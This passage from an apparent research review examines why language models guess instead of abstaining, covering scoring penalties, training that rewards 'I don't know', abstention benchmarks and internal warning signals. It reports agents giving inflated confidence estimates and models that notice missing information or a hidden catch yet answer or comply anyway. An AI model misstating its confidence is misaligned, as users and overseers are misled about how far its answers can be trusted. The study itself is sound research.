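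Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more when the instructions set a larger penalty for errors, but not enough. When an error counted as a loss of 3 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score here means that more than a quarter of the answers they gave were wrong, although they should have answered only when over 75% sure.

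The argument about grading explains why a model would guess, but it doesn't directly explain why agents gave inflated estimates when researchers asked for them, since a student who guesses in an exam can still admit to being only 10% sure. Other effects of training may be involved. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after learning to predict text and less so after reinforcement learning. They also argue that some errors would arise from text prediction alone. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

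### Learning to say "I don't know"

If rewards for guessing cause part of the problem, rewarding abstention should reduce it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can substantially cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Changing the size of the reward shifts the balance between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes.

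Developers are using similar methods. The report on the open models *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training data in which "I don't know" is the right response to some questions, such as those about current statistics with no date attached, or about the calories in a product when the answer depends on the source. This teaches a model to recognise types of question that its developers have judged unanswerable. That is separate from whether a particular model can answer a clear question, since the model may never have learned the answer even if it is public.

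Models often fail to abstain even when the question itself lacks essential information. According to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), frontier models solved most complete problems but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of those with essential information missing. Ordinary reinforcement learning made models better at detecting missing information and at abstaining, but they still sometimes recognised that information was missing and gave a definite answer anyway. Models in the tests of hidden traps did much the same when they mentioned the catch and then complied with the request.

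*PhantomBench* (2026) cites a finding from AbstentionBench, a large collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, that training models to reason makes them abstain less reliably. We would expect this from the grading argument if the training rewards only correct final answers. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists the collection's six kinds of unanswerable question: those that omit a premise, contain a false one, have no known answer, are subjective, are ambiguous, or have an answer that has changed since training.

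### Is the warning missing or unused?

According to the relocation claim, an agent may miss a problem because its representation has dropped what now matters. The findings about unknown names and missing information mostly point to a different fault, in which the representation contains the relevant information but the model does not act on it. Ferrando and colleagues could change whether a model declined by strengthening a signal it already had, and Nguyen and colleagues' classifier found information in the network that the model had not used in its decision. In these cases, a warning computed from the representation can work, and better training may be enough to make the model act on it.

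The results on long programming tasks fit the relocation claim better. The judges' estimates hardly separated successes from failures, and correcting GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence did not change that. But an agent's stated estimate may leave out information that the network contains, as Gemma's answers about unknown names did. To find out how much a model represents about its coming failure, researchers would need to train a classifier on its internal activity during such tasks. Outsiders can do this with open models such as GLM-5.2, but not with models whose weights are secret.

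Some failures may also depend on facts that the agent has not yet looked for. Confidence training could not have put the missing field into the representation beforehand. The judge found it by examining more of the code, which the instruction to search for faults gave it a reason to do. This supports the earlier objection that an agent can look again.

A different kind of failure occurs when a familiar name triggers an answer even though the model lacks the necessary knowledge. The network acts on its signal, but the signal is wrong, so making the model rely on it more would make the mistake worse. Of these cases, this is the closest to the closed runway.

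Most of the evidence for an unused warning comes from kinds of ignorance that people often write about, such as not recognising a name or noticing that a question lacks information. Learning to predict such text may lead a network to represent those situations. A relevance shift may come with no sign that anything is unfamiliar or missing. The car wash question has no such sign, and it has a correct answer, so a model could learn to say "I don't know" to all six kinds of question in AbstentionBench and still wrongly recommend walking.
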